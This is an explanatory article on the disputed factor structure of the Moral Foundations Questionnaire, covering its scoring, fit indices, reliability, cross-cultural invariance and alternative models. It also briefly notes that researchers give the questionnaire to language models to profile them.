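# The disputed factor structure of moral psychology questionnaires and their use to profile language models

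## What does the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ask, and what is a factor structure?

Psychologists use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), a survey of 30 scored questions, to measure how much weight a person gives to five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It is based on moral foundations theory, which tries to explain where moral intuitions come from and why political camps disagree about right and wrong. Researchers have recently also given the questionnaire to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and treated the scores as a model's moral or political profile. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier part of that work.

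The scoring key for every such profile, whether of a person or a model, adds six answers to get one number for each foundation. Adding them clearly makes sense if all six reflect one underlying concern. Psychologists disagree about whether they do, which is a question about the questionnaire's factor structure.

### Moral foundations theory

When the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004, nearly all research in moral psychology dealt with harm, rights and justice. But studies in India, Brazil and the United States had found people who also moralize matters such as food, sex, clothing and prayer, even where nobody gets hurt. Haidt and Joseph searched lists of virtues from many cultures, and evolutionary writing on humans and other primates, for moral concerns that were widespread and had a published account of how a psychological mechanism for them could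 have evolved. They found five this way, without using survey answers. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, contrast this with the usual procedure in research on values, which is to measure many values first and then use factor analysis to reduce them to a few.

Moral foundations theory calls care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individual people, and loyalty, authority and purity the "binding" foundations because they tie people into groups, roles and duties. The theory treats all five as loosely innate, meaning that people are born with an initial form of each, which culture then changes, so people and societies can come to differ widely.

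Graham and his co-authors also proposed that liberals build their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five foundations. In their first study, 1,613 volunteers on a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral judgments. The further right people placed themselves, the lower they rated care and fairness and the higher they rated the binding concerns. These associations were moderate (standardized coefficients of .16 to .34 in size), and people across the political spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant. A second study found the same pattern when participants rated their agreement with concrete moral statements.

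The third study asked people how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. Conservatives wanted more than liberals to violate the binding foundations, as predicted. After controlling for religious attendance and other background variables, they also wanted very slightly more to violate care and fairness, which the hypothesis did not predict. The paper attributes this to a general conservative reluctance to make moral trade-offs. A fourth study counted words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons. In the raw counts, the Unitarian preachers, who were the liberal group, used more loyalty words. The result matched the prediction only after raters had read the most telling words in context.

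### The questionnaire

The standard form of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) has 32 questions in two halves. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) later presented it as a measure of "the full range of moral concerns".

In the first half of the questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant 16 considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One consideration, which counts toward care, is whether somebody behaved cruelly. In the second half, respondents rate their agreement with 16 statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement, which counts toward loyalty, expresses pride in the history of one's country.

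Each half of the questionnaire includes one question to check that respondents are paying attention. In the first half, they rate how morally relevant it is whether someone was good at maths, which nobody should consider relevant. In the second, they rate their agreement with the claim that doing good is better than doing bad. Neither question counts toward any score. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, used the two questions to screen a British sample, which reduced it from 2,271 people to 2,039. The remaining questions are 15 relevance items and 15 judgment items, with three of each for every foundation.

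| Foundation | Evolutionary problem the theory connects it with | Relevance items | Judgment items | Average total of US political moderates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Protecting children | 1, 7, 12 | 17, 23, 28 | 20.2 |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | 2, 8, 13 | 18, 24, 29 | 20.5 |
| Loyalty | Holding coalitions together | 3, 9, 14 | 19, 25, 30 | 16.0 |
| Authority | Getting along within hierarchies | 4, 10, 15 | 20, 26, 31 | 16.5 |
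| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | 5, 11, 16 | 21, 27, 32 | 12.6 |

Scoring is plain addition. The respondent copies the answers into a grid, adds the six numbers in each column and gets five totals between 0 and 30. (Many papers divide by six and report the average on the 0 to 5 scale, which changes nothing of substance.)

The key gives every item the same weight, regardless of how well it captures its foundation. It also reverse-scores no items, so a respondent who tends to choose high numbers scores high on all five foundations. It adds together answers to judgment items, which ask for moral opinions, and relevance items, which ask people to describe how they form moral opinions. Graham and colleagues warned in 2009 that relevance ratings are best read as "self-theories about moral judgment", which need not match how people actually judge. Content also varies within a foundation,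 with the authority items covering social disorder, the roles of men and women, and a soldier's obedience to orders.

### From answers to factors

A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the way answers vary together across respondents. Suppose that people who rate cruelty as highly relevant also tend to rate emotional suffering as highly relevant. The common factor model explains the overlap by something that the two answers share, here a level of concern for care that differs from person to person. For each item it says

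x = ν + λF + ε

where x is a person's answer and F is that person's standing on the factor. The loading λ gives the strength of the relation between the item and the factor. The intercept ν is the answer to expect from someone with an average F, and ε is error, meaning everything about the answer that the factor does not explain (a misreading, a mood, or an opinion about this one topic). If one first rescales every item to an average of zero, ν drops out and the answer is just loading times factor, plus error. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, treat this as a set of regressions in which the predictor happens to be invisible.

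Nobody can check the equation one item at a time, because F is unobserved, but the model also restricts the correlations between items. If two standardized items load on the same factor and their errors are unrelated, their correlation must equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of .8 and .5 imply a correlation of .40. If the items load on different factors, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors. A five-factor model of the MFQ can fail because it has to reproduce all 435 correlations among the thirty items from only 30 loadings and 10 correlations between factors.

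(All of this concerns differences between respondents. A single completed form has no factor structure, because there is nothing for the answers to vary across.)

Researchers do this in two ways. In exploratory factor analysis, every item may load on every factor. The analyst looks for a small number of factors that reproduces the correlations reasonably well, then uses the loadings to interpret each factor. This takes judgment, especially in deciding how many factors to keep. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst fixes the structure beforehand. For example, the cruelty item may load on care, but its loadings on the other four factors must be exactly zero. The MFQ's scoring key translates directly into such a model, with 30 free loadings and 120 zeros. Many small loadings where the model requires zeros worsen its fit, just as a misplaced item does, even if each is too small to matter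 on its own.

Graham and colleagues accepted in 2009 that their theory "asserts a specific factor structure", and they tested five correlated factors against three alternatives: a single factor, an individualizing and a binding factor, and a three-factor scheme from the anthropologist Richard Shweder. As Zangari and colleagues summarize it, however, the theory depends on four claims: that some moral foundations are innate, that culture shapes them, that moral judgment is mostly quick and intuitive, and that there are several moral principles rather than one. These claims do not include a prediction that a 30-item survey will recover exactly five factors. A bad fit might mean that the theory lists the wrong foundations, or only that the items are poor. But separating the theory from the questionnaire does little to help anyone interpret a score, since the score comes from the items.

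### How well does a model fit?

A model can fit better than its rivals and still fit badly, so analysts also check how far the correlations it implies are from those in the data. They usually start with the chi-square statistic (χ²), which increases with both the size of this gap and the sample size. If the model were exactly right, χ² would on average equal the model's degrees of freedom (df), which is the number of variances and covariances in the data minus the number of quantities the model estimates. A model with five correlated factors and 30 items has 465 − 70 = 395 degrees of freedom.

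Write e for the excess, χ² − df, counting it as zero if it comes out negative. Write e₀ for the excess of a baseline model in which no item correlates with any other. With N respondents, the two most common measures of fit are

RMSEA = √( e / (df × (N − 1)) )

CFI = 1 − e / e₀

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size, and its ideal value is 0. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of the baseline's misfit that the model removes, and its ideal value is 1. The CFI formula assumes that the baseline fits worse than the model being tested, as it does in practice.

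Invented numbers show how RMSEA and CFI can diverge. With 1,001 respondents, 395 degrees of freedom and a χ² of 1,580, e is 1,185 and RMSEA is √(1,185 / 395,000), or about .055. If e₀ is 7,900, CFI is .85. If the items had correlated more strongly, so that e₀ was 23,700, and the model's own misfit had stayed the same, RMSEA would still be .055 but CFI would be .95. A model can therefore have a respectable RMSEA and a poor CFI, as in several of the published MFQ tests that Zakharin and Bates list. When items correlate only weakly, there is little for a model to misfit, so a low RMSEA is easy to achieve, whereas CFI measures how much of that weak correlation the model explains.

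The usual cut-offs are a CFI of about .95 or more and an RMSEA of about .06 or less. They come from simulations by Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler, who generated artificial data from known models and looked for cut-offs that separated correct models from incorrect ones. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, point out that those simulations always used three factors and 15 items, and that fit measures also depend on things other than a model's errors, such as the size of the loadings, the sample size and the method of estimation. Hu and Bentler warned against generalizing their values, but most users have ignored the warning. Under older, looser recommendations cited in *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument*, a CFI above .90 is enough and only an RMSEA above .10 rules a model out.

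The cut-offs are conventions based on models with half as many items as the MFQ, so a CFI of .94 in an MFQ study does little to establish whether the model fits well. A CFI of .75 is clearer evidence of poor fit, because a quarter of the baseline model's misfit remains whichever cut-off is used.

### Comparing groups

Comparing two groups' scores requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the factor in the same way in both groups. A model can fit well in both groups without meeting this condition. Metric invariance, the weaker grade, means that the loadings λ in the equation above are equal across the groups. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts ν are equal as well. According to the lecture slides *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*, comparing group averages requires scalar invariance.

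The item about national history shows why. People in a country that had a dictatorship in living memory might answer it one point lower than equally loyal people elsewhere. Their average loyalty total would then be one point lower than that of an equally loyal country, entirely because of their country's history.

In 2009 Graham and colleagues checked whether the loadings were equal across respondents from the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, and found no significant difference. That supports comparing how steeply each foundation rises or falls with political identity in different countries, but not comparing the countries' average levels. The theory's best-known claim, that conservatives put more weight on purity than liberals, also compares averages, so it needs scalar invariance between conservatives and liberals.

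### What Cronbach's alpha can and cannot show

Many papers that use a scale report no factor analysis at all. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, an article on common mistakes in building scales, cites a review in which the only evidence on a measure's quality was often a single number, Cronbach's alpha. Alpha estimates reliability, the share of the variation in a total score that is not error. Widaman and Revelle write it, for a scale of k items, as

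α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

For standardized items this reduces to a formula in the average correlation r̄ between items, which *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* also gives:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

The second formula uses only the number of items and their average correlation, regardless of which items correlate with which. A high alpha therefore does not show that a scale measures one thing. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats an example by the psychologist Jose Cortina, in which a scale has three completely unrelated dimensions and the items within each dimension correlate at .30. Alpha is .28 with six items in total and .64 with eighteen, though both versions have the same three dimensions.

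Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) defend alpha in *Part II*, arguing that it is informative as a lower bound to reliability. A low alpha can also show that items are barely correlated. The four loyalty judgments in the second study of 2009, forerunners of the present items, had an alpha of .24. Solving the second formula for r̄ gives an average correlation of about .07 between them. The four purity judgments had an alpha of .74 and an average correlation of about .42, but an alpha of .74 is compatible with either one factor or two.

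### Four items, one score or two?

An example with made-up numbers shows how to tell. Suppose a purity scale has four standardized items, with A and B about disgust and C and D about religion.

In the first population, all four items load .57 on a single factor. In the second, A and B load .8 on one factor, C and D load .8 on another, and the two factors correlate at .25. The correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, multiplied by the factor correlation if the items load on different factors.

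| | One factor | Two factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A with B, and C with D | .32 | .64 |
| A or B with C or D | .32 | .16 |
| Average of all six correlations | .32 | .32 |
| Alpha | .65 | .65 |

Alpha is the same in both populations. In the second population, doubling the scale to four disgust items and four religion items with the same loadings would raise alpha to .82, which most journals would accept, but there would still be two factors.

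The correlations distinguish the two populations. With one factor, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so multiplying the A–B correlation by the C–D correlation gives the product of all four loadings. Multiplying A–C by B–D, or A–D by B–C, gives the same product, so all three results must be equal. In the first population, each is .32 × .32, or about .10. In the second, the first is .64 × .64, or about .41, and the other two are .16 × .16, or about .03, a pattern that no set of loadings on a single factor can produce. Confirmatory factor analysis is roughly this check applied to all the items at once, with allowance for sampling error.

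If answers run from 0 to 5 and are added up, a respondent who gives 5, 5, 0, 0 and one who gives 0, 0, 5, 5 both total 10. In the first population, adding up the answers loses little information, because the items are interchangeable indicators of one thing and the lopsided answers are mostly noise. In the second population, the two respondents are near opposites, and the total hides the difference between them.

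The same problem affects prediction. Suppose an outcome correlates at .5 with the disgust factor and not at all with the religion factor. In the second population, the outcome then correlates at .44 with the sum of A and B, at zero with the sum of C and D, and at .29 with the four-item total. A researcher who has only the total would report that "purity" predicts the outcome modestly, although A and B predict it more strongly and C and D don't predict it at all. If the outcome rose with one factor as much as it fell with the other, the total would show no relation to it.

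How much the distinction between one and two factors matters depends on how strongly the factors correlate. If the correlation between them were .9 instead of .25, items from different pairs would correlate at .58, compared with .64 for items in the same pair. A large sample would still reject the one-factor model, but for most purposes adding the four items into a single score would be harmless.

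Psychometricians disagree about what factor structure a set of items must have before it makes sense to sum them into one score. Widaman and Revelle, who defend sum scores, hold that a single score is justified when one factor accounts well for the items, but may mislead when the items need two or more. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* argues that a one-factor model is sufficient but not necessary, since other models can also justify a total. That seems right when the total is only a summary, because a total of separate things can be convenient and even predict well. But the MFQ's totals have names, and people use them to say that a person or a language model cares about purity. If the purity items measure separate concerns about disgust and religion, someone with a strong concern for one and none for the other can get a middling purity total.

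The six answers can always be added to give a score between 0 and 30, but if the items do not share one factor, it is unclear what that score means.

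## Do people's answers form the five predicted factors?

In *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011), Graham and colleagues concluded that people's answers do form the five predicted factors. They used answers from visitors to YourMorals.org, where people fill in questionnaires out of curiosity and see their own scores. Four in five people in the sample were American, 87% were white, and the average visitor had at least finished college. *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society* (Akhtar, Francis and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the result: confirmatory factor analysis favored five correlated factors over one, two, three or six. It also favored them over a hierarchical model, in which an individualizing and a binding factor account for all the correlations among the five foundations. Exploratory analyses, including one in the 2011 paper, have tended to find only two factors,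 again individualizing and binding.

Psychologists who doubt the five factors object that the model fits people's answers poorly overall, that some foundations correlate too highly to count as separate, or that the structure changes from one population to the next. A questionnaire can have one of these faults without the others, but they are easy to confuse because the same failed analysis can look like evidence for all three.

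### Better than its rivals

The one-, two- and three-factor models are special cases of the five-factor model. If the loyalty and authority factors correlate at exactly 1, for example, they are a single factor. The five-factor model leaves that correlation free, so its χ² can never be higher than that of a model that merges some of the factors. The comparison only tests whether χ² falls by more than chance would explain. In a sample as large as the 2011 paper's 26,014 Americans, almost any real difference passes that test.

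A five-factor model can fit better than a simpler one and still fit poorly, as a 2017 Finnish study by Kivikangas and colleagues shows. They tested 874 people from a nationally representative sample. χ² was 2,695.6 with two factors and 2,506.1 with five, a drop of 189.5 for nine degrees of freedom. Chance alone would have produced a drop of about nine, so five factors clearly fit better than two. But CFI rose only from .728 to .749 and RMSEA fell only from .081 to .078, so the five-factor model still fit poorly.

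*Correction* (Zakharin and Bates, 2024), an amended table for their 2021 paper, lists fit values from earlier studies. Eleven of the results come from a five-factor model of the full 30 items.

| Sample | Respondents | CFI | RMSEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eastern Europe, YourMorals | 413 | .876 | .043 |
| Turkey, three samples | 1,432 | .850 | .104 |
| Latin America, YourMorals | 411 | .841 | .039 |
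| South Asia, YourMorals | 299 | .838 | .042 |
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | .829 | .063 |
| United States, YourMorals | 26,014 | .824 | .048 |
| Western Europe, YourMorals | 1,670 | .811 | .046 |
| Finland, national sample | 874 | .749 | .078 |
| Hungary, students | 403 | .681 | .091 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | .681 | .068 |
| Sweden, students | 540 | .679 | .072 |

CFI is below .90 in every row. RMSEA meets the usual cut-off of .06 only in the five YourMorals samples, all from the 2011 paper.

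The New Zealand result comes from the first independent test, which Davies, Sibley and Liu published in 2014 as *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. They used a national probability sample, so their respondents had not sought out a morality questionnaire. They compared the five-factor model with one-, two- and three-factor models and with the hierarchical model, and judged the five-factor model's fit "reasonable". Its CFI was only .829, so that judgment depends on trusting RMSEA more than CFI, and they gave an argument for doing so.

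### Is a low CFI misleading?

The two measures lead to different conclusions about the fit of another model from the Finnish study. The researchers added people's self-placement on a liberal–conservative scale to the five-factor model as a predictor of the factors. They reported a χ² of 2,907.0 on 460 degrees of freedom, a CFI of .733 and an RMSEA of .079.

Both measures start from the same excess, 2,907.0 − 460 = 2,447.0. RMSEA spreads it over the degrees of freedom and the respondents:

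√( 2,447.0 / (460 × 873) ) ≈ .078

The published figure is .079, and a few missing answers could explain the difference. CFI compares the model's excess with the baseline model's. A CFI of .733 means that 26.7% of the baseline's excess remains, so the baseline's excess must have been about 2,447.0 / .267, or 9,165, of which the model removed about 6,700. The model's RMSEA is just inside the range of .05 to .08 that *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* (De Buck and Pauwels, 2023) calls fair, but its CFI is well below even the lenient standard of .90.

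The baseline has an RMSEA too. Writing it as RMSEA₀, with df₀ for the baseline's degrees of freedom, and substituting one definition into the other gives

CFI = 1 − (df / df₀) × (RMSEA / RMSEA₀)²

For a five-factor model of 30 items, df is 395 and df₀ is 435, so the first ratio is about .91 and CFI depends mainly on the second. When items correlate weakly, the baseline model is not very wrong, so RMSEA₀ is small and even a model with a low RMSEA gets a poor CFI. The psychologist David Kenny therefore suggests ignoring CFI when the baseline's RMSEA is below .158. At that value, a 30-item model with an RMSEA of .05 has a CFI just above .90. Davies and his co-authors relied on this rule.

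The rule would rule out using CFI in nearly all the published tests. Solving the formula for RMSEA₀ gives a value below .158 in ten of the eleven samples in the table, all except the Turkish one, assuming each study used the plain 30-item model and the standard formulas. In the American sample, RMSEA₀ is about .11, so a model with an RMSEA of .05 would have a CFI of only .81, and a CFI of .95 would require an RMSEA of about .026. Researchers don't generally require an RMSEA that low for other questionnaires, so failing to reach a CFI of .95 is weak evidence against the five factors.

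Critics reply that the low values show that the model is wrong. *Five moral foundations as nonmoral residuals. An alternative model for MFQ* goes too far in claiming that these values favor the baseline over the five-factor model. A CFI of .75 means that the five factors remove three quarters of the baseline's misfit.

A better argument for the critics is that the baseline depends only on the answers, so it stays the same whichever model an analyst fits to them. If weak correlations alone kept CFI down, no other model of the same answers could do much better, but the Finnish researchers found one that did. Their nine-factor model raised CFI to .866 and lowered RMSEA to .059, removing almost half of the excess that five factors had left. They chose the nine factors after seeing where the original model went wrong, so some of the improvement is probably luck. Still, Zakharin and Bates also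 found a better-fitting structure, with seven foundations, and replicated it in new samples.

Differences between countries also count against the weak-correlations defense. The baseline's RMSEA works out to about .12 for the Swedish students and .11 for the Americans, so a high CFI was no harder to reach with the Swedish answers. Yet CFI was .68 in Sweden and .82 in the United States, which means the model fit the Swedish answers worse.

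Weak correlations also make RMSEA look better than it should. RMSEA was better in the United States (.048) than in New Zealand (.063), but the CFIs were almost identical. The five factors explained about the same share of the misfit in both countries, and the American data had less misfit to explain. Someone who uses Kenny's rule to set CFI aside therefore can't take a low RMSEA as proof that the five factors are right.

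### Foundations that are hard to tell apart

Poor fit does not show which part of a model is wrong. The model may, for example, separate two factors that are nearly the same. Correlations between foundation scores give a first indication of whether this is so, even where nobody has reported a factor model.

Recent Norwegian figures illustrate a common pattern. In 2021, a commercial web panel collected answers from 1,282 people, with highly educated adults slightly overrepresented. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses these answers as the human reference in a test of language models.

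| Foundation | Alpha | Correlation with care | With fairness | With loyalty | With authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | .62 | | | | |
| Fairness | .64 | .61 | | | |
| Loyalty | .71 | .37 | .30 | | |
| Authority | .68 | .18 | .08 | .67 | |
| Purity | .72 | .32 | .22 | .64 | .65 |

The alphas of .62 to .72 imply that two items from the same foundation correlate at only about .21 to .30 on average. The binding foundations meanwhile correlate at .64 to .67 with one another, about as highly as scores this noisy can. Random error in two scores lowers the correlation between them, and dividing by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates what it would be without the error. With alpha standing in for reliability, loyalty and authority come out at

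.67 / √(.71 × .68) ≈ .96

After the same correction, care and fairness correlate at .97, purity and loyalty at .90, and purity and authority at .93. Alpha can understate reliability, so the true correlations may be lower. The corrected correlation between care and authority is only .28. The Norwegian scores separate individualizing from binding concerns well, but do little to separate the foundations within each group.

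That limits what a single person's profile can show. Given the alphas, the correlation and the standard deviations (4.5 and 4.6), the difference between a Norwegian's authority and loyalty scores has a reliability of about .08. More than nine tenths of the variation between people in that difference would be error. The reliability is about .06 for care minus fairness. For care minus authority it is .58, which is mediocre but usable. Averages over many people are less affected because random errors largely cancel out.

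In a confirmatory analysis, overlap between factors can leave the model without a valid solution. Suppose every item loads .5 on its factor and care items correlate with fairness items at .30. By the product rule for loadings, the correlation between the two factors would have to be .30 / (.5 × .5) = 1.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Software then either reports the impossible value or fails to converge, meaning that its search never settles on a set of estimates.

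De Buck and Pauwels gave 1,496 students in Ghent, Belgium, the Dutch translation of the 20-item short form, which has two relevance and two judgment items per foundation. The five-factor model did not converge, which they attribute to a very high correlation between fairness and purity. This correlation is odd because fairness is an individualizing foundation and purity is a binding one.

But the alphas in Ghent were only .41 to .53, so the items within each foundation correlated only weakly with each other. When items load weakly on their factors, estimating the correlation between two factors means dividing by a very small number, so even modest correlations between items from different foundations push the estimate toward 1 or beyond. The failure may therefore reflect weak items rather than students who see fairness and purity as the same thing.

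De Buck and Pauwels kept a three-factor model that merged care with fairness and loyalty with authority, and left purity separate. This model also fit badly (CFI = .720, RMSEA = .081), although the care/fairness and loyalty/authority factors were clearly distinct, with a correlation of only .18.

The same students also filled in the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which consists of money questions like those in the third study of 2009. On this scale, a five-factor model converged and fit much better, with a CFI of .940 and an RMSEA of .06. But a single factor reached .900 and .07, and the same three grouped factors as before correlated at .71 to .84. The sacredness scale therefore fits fairly well but hardly separates its foundations, whereas the short questionnaire fits badly even where its factors are well separated.

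### A structure that changes between populations

Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier ran the most ambitious test of the five factors across cultures, published in print in 2020. They used answers to the 20-item form from paid respondents at universities in 27 countries, chosen to represent the world's population better than the mostly Western YourMorals visitors. To guard against fitting a model to chance patterns, they split the countries into three sets of nine, so that they could adjust the model in one set and test it in the next.

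In all nine countries of the first set, the standard five-factor model produced at least one correlation between factors above 1, which is impossible. The model failed this way in the United States and Germany as well as in India and Kenya, so the result does not show a difference between cultures, though it is often cited as evidence that the foundations are not universal.

Iurino and Saucier then pooled the nine countries and looked for a five-factor solution as close as possible to the one from 2011. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the factor they were supposed to measure. The researchers used these results to build a new model that let some items load on more than one factor. It ran in six of the nine countries in the second set but only two of the nine in the third.

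The new model ran in six countries, with 1,906 respondents in total, which allowed the researchers to test measurement invariance there, adding one requirement at a time.

| Requirement across the six countries | CFI | RMSEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same pattern of loadings | .870 | .065 |
| Equal loadings | .819 | .072 |
| Equal loadings and intercepts | .621 | .100 |

This is much better evidence of a difference between populations. The model fits somewhat worse when the loadings have to be equal across countries, and very poorly when the intercepts do too. Researchers who ranked these countries by their average loyalty or purity scores would partly be ranking them by how people answer particular items.

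Iurino and Saucier list several reasons why the questionnaire might perform better in other studies. They used the short form, showed the items in a fixed order, and had only 139 to 411 respondents per country. The short form has two items in each question format per foundation, so they couldn't estimate a model that separated the effect of format from the five foundations.

It is still fair to criticize the short form, because Haidt, on the website for his book The Righteous Mind, describes 20 items as the shortest version of the questionnaire that he and his colleagues are willing to endorse. Bad data are also an unconvincing explanation, since two other questionnaires did better on invariance with the same respondents. One of these, a survey of general beliefs about how the world works, was developed by an international collaboration from the start, whereas the MFQ was developed in the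 West and later used elsewhere.

The main evidence for the five factors comes from Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*. They tested invariance with data from 30 Western and non-Western societies and concluded that the five factors hold in both groups. In their table, Zakharin and Bates list a CFI of .94 for both groups, with an RMSEA of .05 for the 4,971 people in Western countries and .06 for the 1,997 people elsewhere.

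Those are by far the best figures for five factors across cultures, but they cover only the 15 relevance items. When researchers in the Finnish study removed the judgment items, CFI rose from .749 to .923, while RMSEA barely changed, from .078 to .074. Most of the apparent improvement came from the relevance items sharing a format and correlating more strongly with each other, which makes the baseline model fit worse and so raises CFI for the same quality of fit. This may also have raised the values of .94 somewhat, although the RMSEAs are also respectable.

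The figures also come from two large blocks of countries. Two blocks can have similar structures even if the countries within them differ, and a block's fit value does not show those differences. So Doğruyol and his co-authors' result is compatible with Iurino and Saucier's. Five kinds of relevance rating may be distinguishable in much of the world, even if the full set of items does not work the same way in every country.

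Invariance can also fail within one country. In 2016 Davis and colleagues compared Black and White college students in the United States, testing each foundation separately. They found equal loadings but unequal intercepts, so the two groups' averages cannot be compared directly.

De Buck and Pauwels rejected equal loadings for men and women in Ghent, this time with the three-factor model, but their evidence is thin. The test was significant (a χ² difference of 54.2 on 17 degrees of freedom), but with almost 1,500 students it would pick up small differences, and both CFI and RMSEA were slightly better with the loadings held equal. The model also fit neither men nor women well, so it is unclear what the loadings were measuring.

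A result from Pakistan differs more sharply from the theory. Akhtar and colleagues gave the full questionnaire to 370 adults aged 18 to 26 who had always lived in Punjab. The alphas for the five foundations ran from .55 to .70. When the researchers asked for five components, 23 of the 30 items loaded most strongly on the first and none on the last two. With three components, the items split by format. One component consisted of relevance items, apart from a judgment item that loaded equally on two components, and another consisted of judgment items. Both drew on all five foundations. (Three leftover relevance items made up the third.)

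The researchers built two 12-item scales from these, one for relevance and one for judgment. The scales had alphas of .89 and .88 but correlated with each other at only .29. In this sample, whether a question asked about relevance or agreement predicted which answers went together better than whether it was about care or purity. The judgment scale also correlated with how close people felt to their religion (.23), while the relevance scale did not (.03). Akhtar and colleagues suggest that Muslim norms about how to present oneself may affect answers to the more personal judgment items.

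The study had a small sample and no comparison group outside Pakistan. Its analyses were labelled "confirmatory", but they were principal component analyses with a fixed number of components. These do not force any loading to be zero, and they gave no CFI or RMSEA, so the study never tested the five-factor model the way the New Zealand researchers did.

The split by format is probably not limited to Muslim societies. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analyzed five samples totaling 464,229 respondents and found that a bifactor model fit much better once it accounted for the difference between relevance and judgment items.

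## Do other structures or the revised questionnaire fit better?

Several other structures fit answers to the 30 items better than the five factors do. Wormley and colleagues made the smallest change, keeping the five foundations and adding a method factor for each question format to account for the format's own effect on answers.

### Allowing for the question format

In the five-factor model, an answer depends on one foundation and on error. A bifactor model gives each item a second loading:

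x = ν + λF + μM + ε

F is still the respondent's standing on the foundation. M is a method factor that all items in one half of the questionnaire share, one for the relevance items and another for the judgment items, and μ is the item's loading on M. Someone who calls almost every consideration extremely relevant has a high M for the relevance items and will rate cruelty highly even without any special concern about it.

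Models of this kind usually treat F and M as uncorrelated, so the variance of a six-item total splits into separate parts. If every factor has a variance of 1,

variance of total = (sum of the six λ)² + (sum of μ for the three relevance items)² + (sum of μ for the three judgment items)² + sum of the six error variances

Dividing the first part by the whole gives the share of the total that reflects the foundation. The formula adds the loadings before squaring them because a factor shifts all its items in the same direction, whereas errors partly cancel out.

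Suppose, using invented numbers, that every item loads .5 on its foundation and .4 on its method factor. The right-hand column of the table adds a general factor, such as a habit of choosing high numbers, on which all 30 items load .3.

| Part of the total's variance | Foundation and method factors | With a general factor as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation | 9.00 (58%) | 9.00 (50%) |
| Method factors | 2.88 (19%) | 2.88 (16%) |
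| General factor | none | 3.24 (18%) |
| Error | 3.54 (23%) | 3.00 (17%) |
| Whole total | 15.42 | 18.12 |
| Alpha | .73 | .80 |

Adding the general factor raises alpha from .73 to .80 but lowers the share of variance that reflects the foundation from 58% to half. Alpha rises whenever items correlate more strongly, even when the stronger correlation comes from how people use the scale.

The extra factors also make different foundations appear related. With these loadings, the totals for two completely unrelated foundations would correlate at .19 because they share the method factors, and at .34 if they also share the general factor.

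Correlations with other variables change too. An outcome that correlates at .5 with the foundation, and with nothing else in the questionnaire, would correlate with the total at .38 without the general factor and at .35 with it. The correlation with the total can instead be too high if the outcome is itself a list of statements to agree or disagree with, because it may then share the judgment method factor.

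Wormley and colleagues found that using the bifactor model changed how strongly the foundations correlated with many attitudes, cognitive styles and measures of moral decision-making. In a 2022 conference poster, *You Are Measuring Moral Foundations Wrong, and It Makes a Big Difference*, Wormley, Grimm and colleagues had already reported a big difference for political attitudes. They recommend keeping the relevance items and modeling the two formats, rather than dropping those items as others have proposed. It is still unclear what the method factors measure.

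A study that adds up the six answers for a foundation still gets a total that mixes the foundation with question format and error, however well the bifactor model fits.

### Seven foundations

In 2019, Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa added method factors to the five foundations in a sample of 1,042 people in Britain. They considered the resulting CFI of .91 too low and rejected the questionnaire. Zakharin and Bates also started with method factors, but looked for what was still missing from the model. They split their own British sample at random, built a new model on 1,020 people and checked it on the other 1,019.

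They first added an individualizing and a binding factor that load directly on the items. Then they examined the residuals, the correlations between items that the model left unexplained. Items within two groups were still correlated, so they made each group a new foundation.

| Foundation in the new model | What its items are about |
| --- | --- |
| Care | The same six items as before |
| Fairness | The same six items as before |
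| Loyalty to clan | Betraying one's group, lack of loyalty, standing by family members who did wrong, being a team player |
| Loyalty to country | Love of country, pride in its history, a soldier's obedience |
| Hierarchy | Respect for authority (two items), conforming to traditions, causing chaos or disorder |
| Purity | Standards of purity and decency, disgusting acts (two items), unnatural acts |
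| Sanctity | What God would approve of, chastity, different roles for men and women |

The old purity items split into separate groups, much as the disgust and religion items did in the invented example. Two items scored as authority also grouped with items from outside that foundation. The item on a soldier's obedience grouped with love of country, and the item on the roles of men and women grouped with God and chastity.

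Finally, Zakharin and Bates added two factors on which all 30 items load. They let the loadings on one of them, which they call a moral "tilt", be positive or negative, and found that it ran from the political left to the right. The loading was .35 for the statement that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, and −.54 for the statement that all children need to learn respect for authority.

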